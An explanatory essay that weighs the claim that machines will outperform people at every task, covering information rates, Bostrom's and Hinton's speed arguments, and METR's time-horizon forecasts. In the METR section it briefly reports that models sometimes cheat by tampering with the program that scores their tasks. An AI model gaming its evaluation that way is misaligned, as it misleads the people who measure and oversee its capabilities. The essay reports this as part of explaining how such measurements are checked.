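# Human and machine information processing compared: does the evidence show that machines will outperform people across tasks?

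## What is compared, and what the claim says

Comparisons of human and machine information processing began in the early 1950s, when psychologists started measuring people with the mathematics that Claude Shannon had devised for communication lines. Today's comparisons are mostly between people and artificial intelligence (AI), and some of those who make them conclude that machines will end up better than people at everything. Zheng and Meister (2024) write in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that "machines will excel at any task currently performed by humans". The only reason they give is that the computing power of machines doubles every two years.

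The sentence is an aside. Zheng and Meister are biologists at the California Institute of Technology, and their paper is about why people act on only about 10 bits of information per second when their senses gather about a billion. The aside's premise concerns how much arithmetic machines can do, and its conclusion concerns how well they will do tasks. That conclusion, the outperformance claim, is that machines will do better than people at every task people now perform, or nearly every one. Other writers argue for it in other ways, so it could be true even if this argument fails. What counts as evidence depends on a few units and on some ordinary words ("faster", "every task", "people") that different authors use quite differently.

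### The units

A bit is the information someone gains on learning which of two equally likely things is the case, such as the result of a fair coin toss. A well-chosen yes-or-no question in Twenty Questions yields one bit because the answer halves the number of possibilities, so twenty questions can single out one item among $2^{20}$, about a million. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the average gain is smaller. The general formula is Shannon's entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possibility. It gives about 0.47 bits per toss for a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. English text is also predictable, so a letter carries only about 1 bit, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys.

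Information throughput is the number of task-relevant bits that a person or machine turns into correct output per second. A fast copy-typist strikes about 10 keys a second, at about 1 bit each, which makes 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) points out that pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds nothing, because the text is the same. The task determines what to count. Without one, an observer who recorded a typist's finger movements in microns would get far more bits than one who recorded them in centimetres, and neither number would mean much. Zheng and Meister therefore take the entropy of the person's actions and subtract the noise, which is the part that remains unpredictable even to someone who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. For a typist who makes no mistakes, they set the noise at zero. They concede that throughput would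 be hard even to define for activities such as dancing or dreaming. Bits per second can compare people and machines only where there is a criterion for getting the task right, which matters for a claim about every task.

Latency is the delay between an input and the response to it. A motorcycle might take one passenger across town in twenty minutes while a coach takes fifty passengers in forty, so the motorcycle has the lower latency and the coach the higher throughput. In people, too, latency can change while throughput stays the same. In 1952 the psychologist Hick had people respond to one of up to ten lamps with a matching movement, and their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains that this result implies a constant rate of information gain. Hyman repeated the experiment a year later and put the rate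 at about 5 bits per second.

Work is serial when one step has to wait for another, and parallel when several run at once. A supermarket that opens ten tills instead of one can serve ten times as many customers, but each trolley still takes as long to scan. So parallel work raises throughput but does little to reduce the latency of a single job, unless that job splits into independent parts. Brains work both in parallel and serially. The retina sends about a million signals in parallel, but Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time.

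Engineers measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as adding the next price to a shopping bill. A shopper who adds one price a second works at 1 FLOP/s. (FLOP without the "/s" counts the total number of operations, however long they take.) No fixed rate converts FLOP/s into bits per second, because FLOP/s measures how much arithmetic a system does, while bits per second measures its throughput, the information that comes out. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the brain performs at most about $10^{17}$ operations per second, yet a person types at 10 bits per second.

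The usual unit for language models, the systems behind chatbots, is the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. A 300-word letter is roughly 400 tokens.

### How a language model learns and works

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of mathematical functions whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The largest networks have between $10^{11}$ and $10^{12}$ weights, according to *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay on how these systems are affecting the mathematics profession. Developers begin with random weights and feed the network text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, and usually some further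 training on examples of good answers, the developers release the model, and its weights normally stay fixed from then on. To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It therefore produces its output one token at a time, although much of the arithmetic for each token runs in parallel. Whatever a user explains during a conversation becomes part of the text from which the model computes these probabilities, but it does not change the weights.

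People, unlike models, don't have separate phases for learning and working, so anyone comparing the two has to decide which stages to match. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, makes a related point about theoretical measures of intelligence: a learning algorithm should be compared with another learning algorithm, and a trained model with something that has seen the same data. By that logic, a person's childhood and schooling correspond to a model's training, and a first day in a new job corresponds to a new task given to the model after release. The match is loose, because evolution gives a child some of what a model has to get from training, but it is better than comparing a finished model with a person who is still learning.

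### What "faster" can mean

A machine can be faster than a person by responding sooner, producing more per second, or learning sooner, and none of these guarantees the others. A thousand copies of a language model produce a thousand times as much text as one copy, but no reader gets the first word any earlier. An emergency brake must respond quickly but has almost no information to put out, whereas translating an archive takes a lot of output and a minute's wait for the first page is acceptable.

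Genewein and colleagues also distinguish how fast a system takes in and puts out data from how fast it processes data internally. Current language models can take in several books within seconds. Internal processing can become faster through quicker sequential steps or more steps at once, and Genewein and colleagues expect this to give machines an advantage over biological brains even if the returns diminish.

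Quicker learning differs from the others because it concerns change in what a system can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) treats the speed and efficiency of acquiring new skills as the central quantity for judging AI, ahead of any checklist of skills already acquired. Learning speed can be measured in hours or in the amount of data or practice needed. A program might play thousands of rounds of a game overnight and so learn it in fewer hours than a person, while needing far more rounds. Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or practice. Researchers sometimes deliberately remove the advantage in hours. For example, one milestone in a survey of AI researchers was to beat novices at half of a set of Atari video games after 20 minutes of play.

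In comparisons of people with machines, "learning rate" means the speed of learning. Engineers also use the term for a training setting that controls how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step. Raising that setting does not make a model a better learner, and setting it too high can ruin the training.

The argument from speed can also succeed by definition. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) allows a system to outperform people in generality, quality, speed or other measures. If speed alone is enough, a machine that does the same work as a person in half the time has already outperformed that person. The claim that machines will outperform people is therefore only interesting if "better" includes the quality of the result.

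### Four readings of the claim

The weakest reading is that for each task some machine does it better than people, even if that machine is good at nothing else. Chess engines play chess better than people, and the program AlphaGo plays Go better than anyone alive. On a scale of AI performance by Morris and colleagues, AlphaGo is superhuman at Go and, as *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) puts it, "not competent at anything else". Zheng and Meister's plural, "machines", is consistent with this reading.

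The claim that one system can beat people at all tasks is much stronger than the claim that for every task there is some machine that can beat people, though the two are easily confused. Genewein and colleagues mean a single system when they define artificial superintelligence, and they exclude AlphaGo by name. Someone could put thousands of specialist programs behind one screen and call the result a single system, but it would still differ from a general system on tasks for which nobody had built a specialist. Such tasks also make the claim difficult to test, because no one can try every task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses the set.

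Another reading of the claim requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Their wording does not require a single system to do every task. A machine could be better than people at a task for years before it made economic sense to use it. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of computing a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years.

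The last reading is about whole jobs. Grace and colleagues also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. The date by which respondents saw an even chance of this was about seventy years later than their date for machines that beat people at every task, even though an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the gap is still 56 years in the newest round of the survey. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ. They suggest, among other possibilities, that respondents thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or that they considered whether employers would actually replace people, not just whether machines could.

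Another question in the same survey gives little support to the explanation based on physical work. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, computing and mathematics was the most common category of answer, and no manual trade was in the top five. The respondents were AI researchers, so some may have named their own job. Whatever the right explanation is, forecasts about tasks are poor evidence about jobs.

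### Which tasks, and which people

The readings leave open whether "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and whether "people" means average people or world champions. Authors settle both points differently, sometimes while using the same term. HLMI, for example, refers to a different threshold in each of three sources. It stands for "high-level machine intelligence" in the survey by Grace and colleagues and in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), and for "human-level machine intelligence" in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

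| Source and term | Tasks | Physical work | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Meister, no special term | any task people now perform | yes; driving is one of their examples | not stated |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | every task | yes, on the wording | human workers |
| Grace and colleagues, full automation of labour | all occupations | yes | human workers |
| *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, HLMI | most professions | where the profession involves it | a typical human |
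| AI Futures Project, HLMI | every cognitive task | no | humans, not further specified |
| Genewein and colleagues, human-level AI | most cognitive tasks | no | the median human |
| Genewein and colleagues, superintelligence | virtually all human tasks and domains | in principle, though they leave forecasts about robotics aside | large groups of experts |

The scale by Morris and colleagues is the most explicit about which people machines are compared with. Its upper levels, listed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the top level is a system that outperforms all humans. A general system must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, so a machine could reach the top of the scale without being able to wire a house. Comparing machines with skilled adults sets a higher standard than comparing them with the whole population. For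 example, the median among people who can translate from Finnish is far above the median of the population, most of whom cannot do it at all. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) illustrates the lower standard with a joke in which a buyer complains that a "human-level" system has failed two tasks, and the makers reply that most people cannot do them either.

The date when a machine first outperforms people can shift by years depending on which people it is compared with. Chess programs beat ordinary club players long before May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. The tools people have also matter. Genewein and colleagues point out that human performance changes as better technology makes people more capable, and that in the extreme people could match a superintelligence by first building one. To avoid this problem, they imagine tens of thousands of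 well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Few comparisons are that careful, and a machine's result against people without tools is weak evidence of how it would compare with people who have them.

There are three main views of the claim that machines will outperform people. The first is that machines will surpass people because they are faster. The second is that test results, which have risen steeply, will keep rising until machines surpass people. The third, held by critics of the other two, is that neither speed nor test scores settle the matter. People who hold these views disagree about how large the speed gap is in comparable units and whether speed produces more finished work and better work. They also disagree about how much data and practice people and machines need to learn, how well each handles unfamiliar tasks, and what a score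 on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) shows about general ability.

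## The view that faster machines will surpass people

Zheng and Meister's sentence about computing power doubling every two years is the shortest version of the argument from speed, but others have given the argument more support. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain. Zheng and Meister also give a measurement of how slowly people act. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that copies of a machine can pool what they learn in a way that people cannot.

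### Faster parts

Bostrom argues that machines have a hardware advantage over brains in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts reproduces as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while processors can communicate by light, at 300 million metres per second.

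These ratios matter most for serial work, such as calculating where a billiard ball will be after a thousand bounces. Bostrom estimates that anything the brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain compensates by doing many steps at once, which works well for recognising a face but not for predicting the ball's position.

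Signal speed also limits size. If any two parts of a brain have to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart, the distance a signal covers in 5 milliseconds at 120 metres per second. Light covers 1,500 kilometres in the same time, so Bostrom concludes that an electronic system with the same delay could be about as big as a dwarf planet. A person's somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons also have to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse and be connected to another warehouse of machines. Bostrom adds that microprocessors don't tire after a few hours, and that a machine's working memory could hold more than the four or five items a person can hold in mind.

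In 2014 Bostrom still thought that the brain compared well with computers in total computing power, and that only the best supercomputers had come within the range of estimates for it. His case rests on how much further hardware can improve. (A neuron's firing and a processor's tick are also different kinds of event, so ten million is not a ratio of thinking speeds.)

Faster parts could make a faster mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes what he calls a speed superintelligence, which could do what a person does, only faster. A mind running a thousand times as fast as a person's would get through a 2,000-hour working year in two hours, and a ten-second wait for someone's answer would feel like nearly three hours. The guide suggests that a speed superintelligence might partly cope with such a slow world by being very tiny or virtual.

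Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence from a collective one, which consists of many smaller minds working together, and from a quality one, which can do intellectual work that people in practice can't. The guide compares them to bakers, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Speed usually helps more than numbers. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one would.

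Faster thinking isn't in itself better thinking. But Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, presumably because a fast enough mind could spend its extra time designing a cleverer one. So someone can hold the speed view without equating quick thinking with good thinking, because speed could improve quality indirectly.

### How slowly people act

Bostrom's figures describe components, while Zheng and Meister estimate the output of a whole person. They calculate 10 bits per second for a copy-typist who types 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second, at 5 characters a word and about 1 bit a character. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister reaches the same figure by estimating that the typist could type about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second. Picking one of them takes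 about 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Typists depend on the predictability of English, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters. A presenter who speaks at the recommended 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second.

Typing speed might be limited by the typist's fingers, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates taking information in from acting on it. They chose blindfold speedcubing, in which the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. When Tommy Cherry set a world record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. A cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements, or roughly $2^{65}$, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. (Zheng and Meister give $4.3 \times 10^{16}$, but that must be a misprint, because their $2^{65}$ matches the larger number.) Competitors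 tend to divide their time about equally between studying and solving, whereas solving would take far longer if their hands were the main obstacle.

A cuber has to remember the arrangement for only about ten seconds, so Zheng and Meister also looked at contests that demand longer memory. In Speed Cards, contestants study a shuffled pack and begin recalling its order five minutes after first seeing it. A pack has $52!$ possible orders, about $2^{226}$. The 2018 record holder studied it for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. In another contest, the record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes. Each digit is one bit, so the rate was 4.9 bits per second.

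Zheng and Meister collected rates for a dozen activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing between responses in a laboratory | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
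| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"About 10" is therefore a round number for a tenfold range, and some neuroscientists think it is too low. But even 50 bits per second is tiny compared with what the senses take in. A cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in each eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round sensory input to $10^9$ bits per second and divide by 10, which gives a ratio of $10^8$. This ratio compares what a person's senses gather with what the same person does with it, so it doesn't measure the lead that machines have over people.

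Zheng and Meister compare machines to a species that lives at a faster pace. They argue that 10 bits per second is enough for people because our ancestors settled in surroundings that change slowly. Machines can go much faster, and programs may play against people in StarCraft tournaments only if they are slowed to a rate of actions that people can sustain. Zheng and Meister find it quaint to ask whether driverless cars will match people in traffic, because the roads suit creatures that process 10 bits per second. They predict that once the last human driver retires, "we can update the infrastructure for machines with cognition at kilobits/s". People would then have to stay off the roads, much as snails should today.

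A kilobit is a thousand bits, so this prediction puts machines perhaps a few hundred times ahead of people, far short of Bostrom's ten million. Zheng and Meister don't derive the figure from the measured output of any machine. The prediction also suggests that extra speed is useful only where the surroundings demand it. They say that people need 10 bits per second only in the worst situations, and that the world usually changes more slowly. A car that processes kilobits per second would need little of its capacity on today's roads. Rebuilding the roads would give it a decisive advantage, but would also change the task.

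They also estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person puts out, although the brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons. They attribute much of the gap between the neurons' combined capacity and the person's output to the central parts of the brain handling one task at a time. In the brain, at least, the capacity of the parts is a very poor predictor of the output of the whole. Engineers can choose a different design for a machine, but they would still have to measure its output to know how much it gets done, rather than infer it from the speed of its parts.

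### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton long thought that computer models were less powerful than brains. He changed his mind mainly because identical machines can easily share what they have learned, and less because of the speed of any single machine. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he describes thousands of identical copies of a model that each train on a different dataset and average the changes to their weights.

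Copies of one network start with the same weights on different computers. Each copy receives different data and computes how its weights should change to do better on those data. The copies then exchange these changes, and each applies the average. For example, if one copy computes that a weight should rise from 2.4 to 2.6 and another computes that it should stay at 2.4, both set it to 2.5. The copies are still identical, so they can repeat the procedure with new data, and each benefits from data that only the others have seen.

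People can't do this because, as Hinton says in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), each person's neurons work slightly differently and have different connections. Even a full list of the connection strengths in someone else's brain would be no use to him, so people have to use language instead. In the abstract of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he describes an equivalent process for machines that, like brains, depend on the quirks of their own hardware. A younger machine learns to mimic the outputs of an older one. He calls this slow and painful, and whatever the older machine has not passed on is lost with its hardware.

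Hinton told the podcast that a sentence contains perhaps 100 bits and that people are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second. This agrees with Zheng and Meister's arithmetic, since a sentence of 20 five-letter words has 100 characters at about 1 bit each and takes their typist ten seconds. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weights, which is as many bits as ten billion sentences contain. He concludes that machines are billions of times better than people at sharing information, and he uses this to explain why a chatbot with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain can know thousands of times more than any one person.

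The argument requires that the copies be identical and that the sharing take place during training, conditions that popular versions tend to leave out. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, quotes Hinton as saying that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". In OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean article whose title asks whether copies of an AI really learn and share instantly, a physicist argues that the weights of a released model stay fixed while people use it. A chatbot that learned something from one user would therefore not know it in every other conversation, although Hinton's quotation alone might suggest that it would.

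He also objects that one copy's data may favour raising a weight while another copy's data favour lowering it. This is less of a problem than he suggests, because averaging produces a compromise, and developers routinely train large networks this way. The difficulty is greater when copies train separately for a long time. One copy might learn to detect cats with one unit and dogs with another, while a second copy does the reverse. Averaging their weights will then make both units respond weakly to both animals, and the combined network may be worse than either copy. AI Impacts' text from Bostrom contains a similar reservation that machines can swap memories directly only if they store them in a standard format, which not every pair of machines will share.

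Even when both conditions hold, a trillion bits of weights are not a trillion bits of knowledge. Let $w$ be the weights that the copies share, $D$ the data that one copy has read since the last exchange, and $\Delta w$ the change it computes. If the training procedure involves no random choices, $w$ and $D$ determine $\Delta w$ completely, so

$$H(\Delta w \mid w) \le H(D \mid w).$$

A copy that already has the weights can't gain more information from a change to them than from the data that produced the change. Random choices in training can add bits to the change, but those bits aren't knowledge about anything. Suppose a copy reads one new sentence of 100 bits. Training on it may slightly alter all trillion weights, and the copy may send a trillion bits to the others, but they contain at most 100 bits of new information.

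Hinton is therefore comparing the information in the message, for people, with the size of the file, for machines. Zheng and Meister's figures show how much these can differ even within one brain. They estimate that specifying the strength of every connection in a brain would take about $5 \times 10^{14}$ bits. A person who took in 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire only about $3 \times 10^{10}$ bits, less than a ten-thousandth of that.

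A fairer count still leaves machines well ahead. If a thousand copies each read a million characters between exchanges, together they take in at most about a billion bits, a thousandth of Hinton's trillion. A person taking in 10 bits per second would need more than three years without a break to match that. The advantage comes from the number of copies reading at once, and the exchange of weights lets them all benefit. This count does not measure how much a network learns from each sentence it reads.

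### The argument as a list of premises

Put together, the arguments of Bostrom, Zheng and Meister, and Hinton look like this:

1. Machines have parts that work and communicate millions of times faster than the parts of a brain, and engineers can keep adding more of them.
2. With such parts, a machine can do the mental work of any task in less time than a person, who acts on only about 10 bits per second.
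3. Copies of a machine can pool what they learn, so machines also gain knowledge faster.
4. Computing power will keep growing, so a machine that is too slow for some task today will eventually be fast enough.
5. Speed is what limits human performance: people would do any task better if they could process information faster, and they don't fall short for want of a better method, more data or more access to the world.
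6. Therefore machines will do every task better than people.

Bostrom supplies premise 1 and Hinton supplies premise 3. Zheng and Meister's measurement supports premise 2, and their sentence about doubling is a version of premise 4. None of them states premise 5, but without it the first four premises show only that machines will finish sooner. (Bostrom and Hinton also have arguments that don't rely on speed, so the list is not a full account of what either of them believes.)

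Premise 5 is true for some tasks. Zheng and Meister note that a chess player who could examine many lines of play at once, instead of one after another, would have a powerful advantage in a timed game. But the premise is plainly false for other tasks. A faster calculator doesn't correct a wrong formula, a doctor waiting for a blood test can't replace the result by thinking harder, and bread dough takes as long to rise for a quick baker as for a slow one. Because the conclusion is about every task, it needs premise 5 to hold for every task.

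The history of AI gives the premise some support. In the early 1970s the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI research in Britain. John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, argued that symbol-manipulating programs could compute anything computable, and Lighthill replied that they could not do so efficiently. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton says that both men assumed computers would not become a million times faster, and that Lighthill was right on that assumption. If speed doubles every two years, a millionfold increase takes about forty years, so one that began in 1973 would finish around 2013. In 2012 two of Hinton's students, with his help, built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks. Hinton's own first attempts at Edinburgh had run for hours on a computer whose 64 kilobytes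 of memory he shared with about forty other researchers. Faster machines therefore helped make an approach work that most people had dismissed.

But researchers who preferred symbolic programs had access to faster computers too, and Hinton credits Lighthill with seeing decades early that their approach "wasn't the way to go". To succeed, neural networks needed a good way to learn as well as fast computers. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), Hinton says that the basic problem was how to decide whether to strengthen or weaken each connection. The solution was backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from its errors to find how each weight contributed to them. Hinton lists both backpropagation and the ability to share weights as advantages of digital machines.

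Hinton told the podcast that machines would "get to be better than us at everything", and guessed that this would happen in ten to twenty years. In the same interview he said that it might take fifty years. He also said that training on human data might somehow keep machines from becoming much smarter than people. He expected machines to take a long time to match people at physical manipulation, and suggested plumbing as a career.

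People who hold the speed view can reply that premise 5 is stronger than they need. They could instead use Bostrom's idea that speed can lead to quality, and argue that fast machines will overcome whatever limits performance sooner than people will. This is plausible when the limit is a lack of methods in a field such as mathematics, where a machine can try out an idea and check the result on a computer. It is less plausible when the missing knowledge has to come from outside the computer. To test how a new variety of wheat copes with a dry summer, a machine could plan the trial in a second and plant a thousand fields at once, but it would still have to wait for the summer to get the results.

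## The view that rising test results will carry machines past people

Machines have been doing better on tests for years, and if that continues, their results will eventually pass people's. Someone can accept this argument without believing that speed is what limits people, and without a theory of how brains or machines work. The argument does require a measure that forecasters can extend into the future, a trend that lasts, and a reason to think that what holds for the tested tasks also holds for the rest.

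Most benchmarks are poor measures for this purpose. Scores can't go above 100%, so even a steep rise has to flatten. Some scores also start artificially low. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, excludes questions that the best models could answer when it was made. A rise from near zero therefore partly reflects that selection. Kwa and his colleagues, most of whom work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed a scale with no ceiling. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take skilled people.

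### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to do a set of tasks. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software. People took between 1 and 30 seconds on 66 of them and between a minute and 30 hours on another 97. The other 7 were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One of the shortest tasks, picking out which of four files is a shell script, took 3 seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster, took 8 hours. METR hired and timed programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists with about five years' experience on average. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time instead.

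Then METR gives the same tasks to a model, about eight times each, inside a harness (software that lets the model run programs and see the results). A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time $t$, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted parameters. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The number $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting $p = 0.8$ gives an 80% horizon of $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$, which in 2025 was typically between a sixth and a quarter of $h$. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of an hour might have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The same curve would give it a 20% chance on a five-hour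 task.

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). It is low for a product, but METR's skilled professionals succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR leaves out the failures when it calculates how long a task takes. Some of the people who failed may have given up. Even so, the people in the comparison don't always succeed either.

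### The series so far

Horizons have grown from seconds to days. The table combines figures from Kwa and colleagues, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and Marcus's article. The newest value is third-hand, from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites a report by The Information on METR's November 2026 update.

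| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | The Decoder |
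| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours | Marcus |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | Faisal |

The horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling every 207 days, about seven months, from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the latest update. The horizon grows a little more than threefold a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

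The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to another set of programming problems, SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. They suspect that the people who estimated times for that set underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which would make early models look worse than they were and the growth look faster.

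The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. METR needs both tasks the model fails and tasks it completes to estimate a horizon, and it has few long tasks. Lee reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR warned in May 2026 that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

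METR has changed its task suite twice since 2025, so the earliest and latest results in the series come from partly different tasks. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new suite. That may be why Lee lists GPT-5 at three hours, while one passage on METR's results page still lists it at 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second change on 20 November. Its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

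Models also sometimes cheat, earning the score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that marks it. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions could change a model's horizon considerably.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining the results of many benchmarks into a single score, has risen more evenly. The best score has climbed by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the pace has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

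Index points don't measure hours, but in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 to 16.4 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.7 to 4.3 months, close to METR's recent figures. This is only weak confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

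### When month-long tasks would arrive

Suppose the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $d$ months. It reaches a longer time $H$ after

$$T = d \,\log_2 \frac{H}{H_0}$$

months. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. From 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a month is $\log_2(167/40) \approx 2.1$ doublings away. That takes about 8 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 14 if it doubles every seven.

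| Task length and success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| One month, 80% | February 2028 | March 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours), 50% | July 2028 | December 2029 |

The second row assumes that the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. The two doubling times give dates six months apart for month-long tasks. The gap grows with every doubling, so it reaches seventeen months for year-long tasks. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that machines would reach month-long tasks around mid-2029 on the long-run trend, or perhaps in 2027 on the faster recent one.

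Both columns assume that the doubling time stays the same. If AI systems speed up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the last, and even a small, persistent acceleration would change the forecast greatly. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the times are 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, and their total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings there are.

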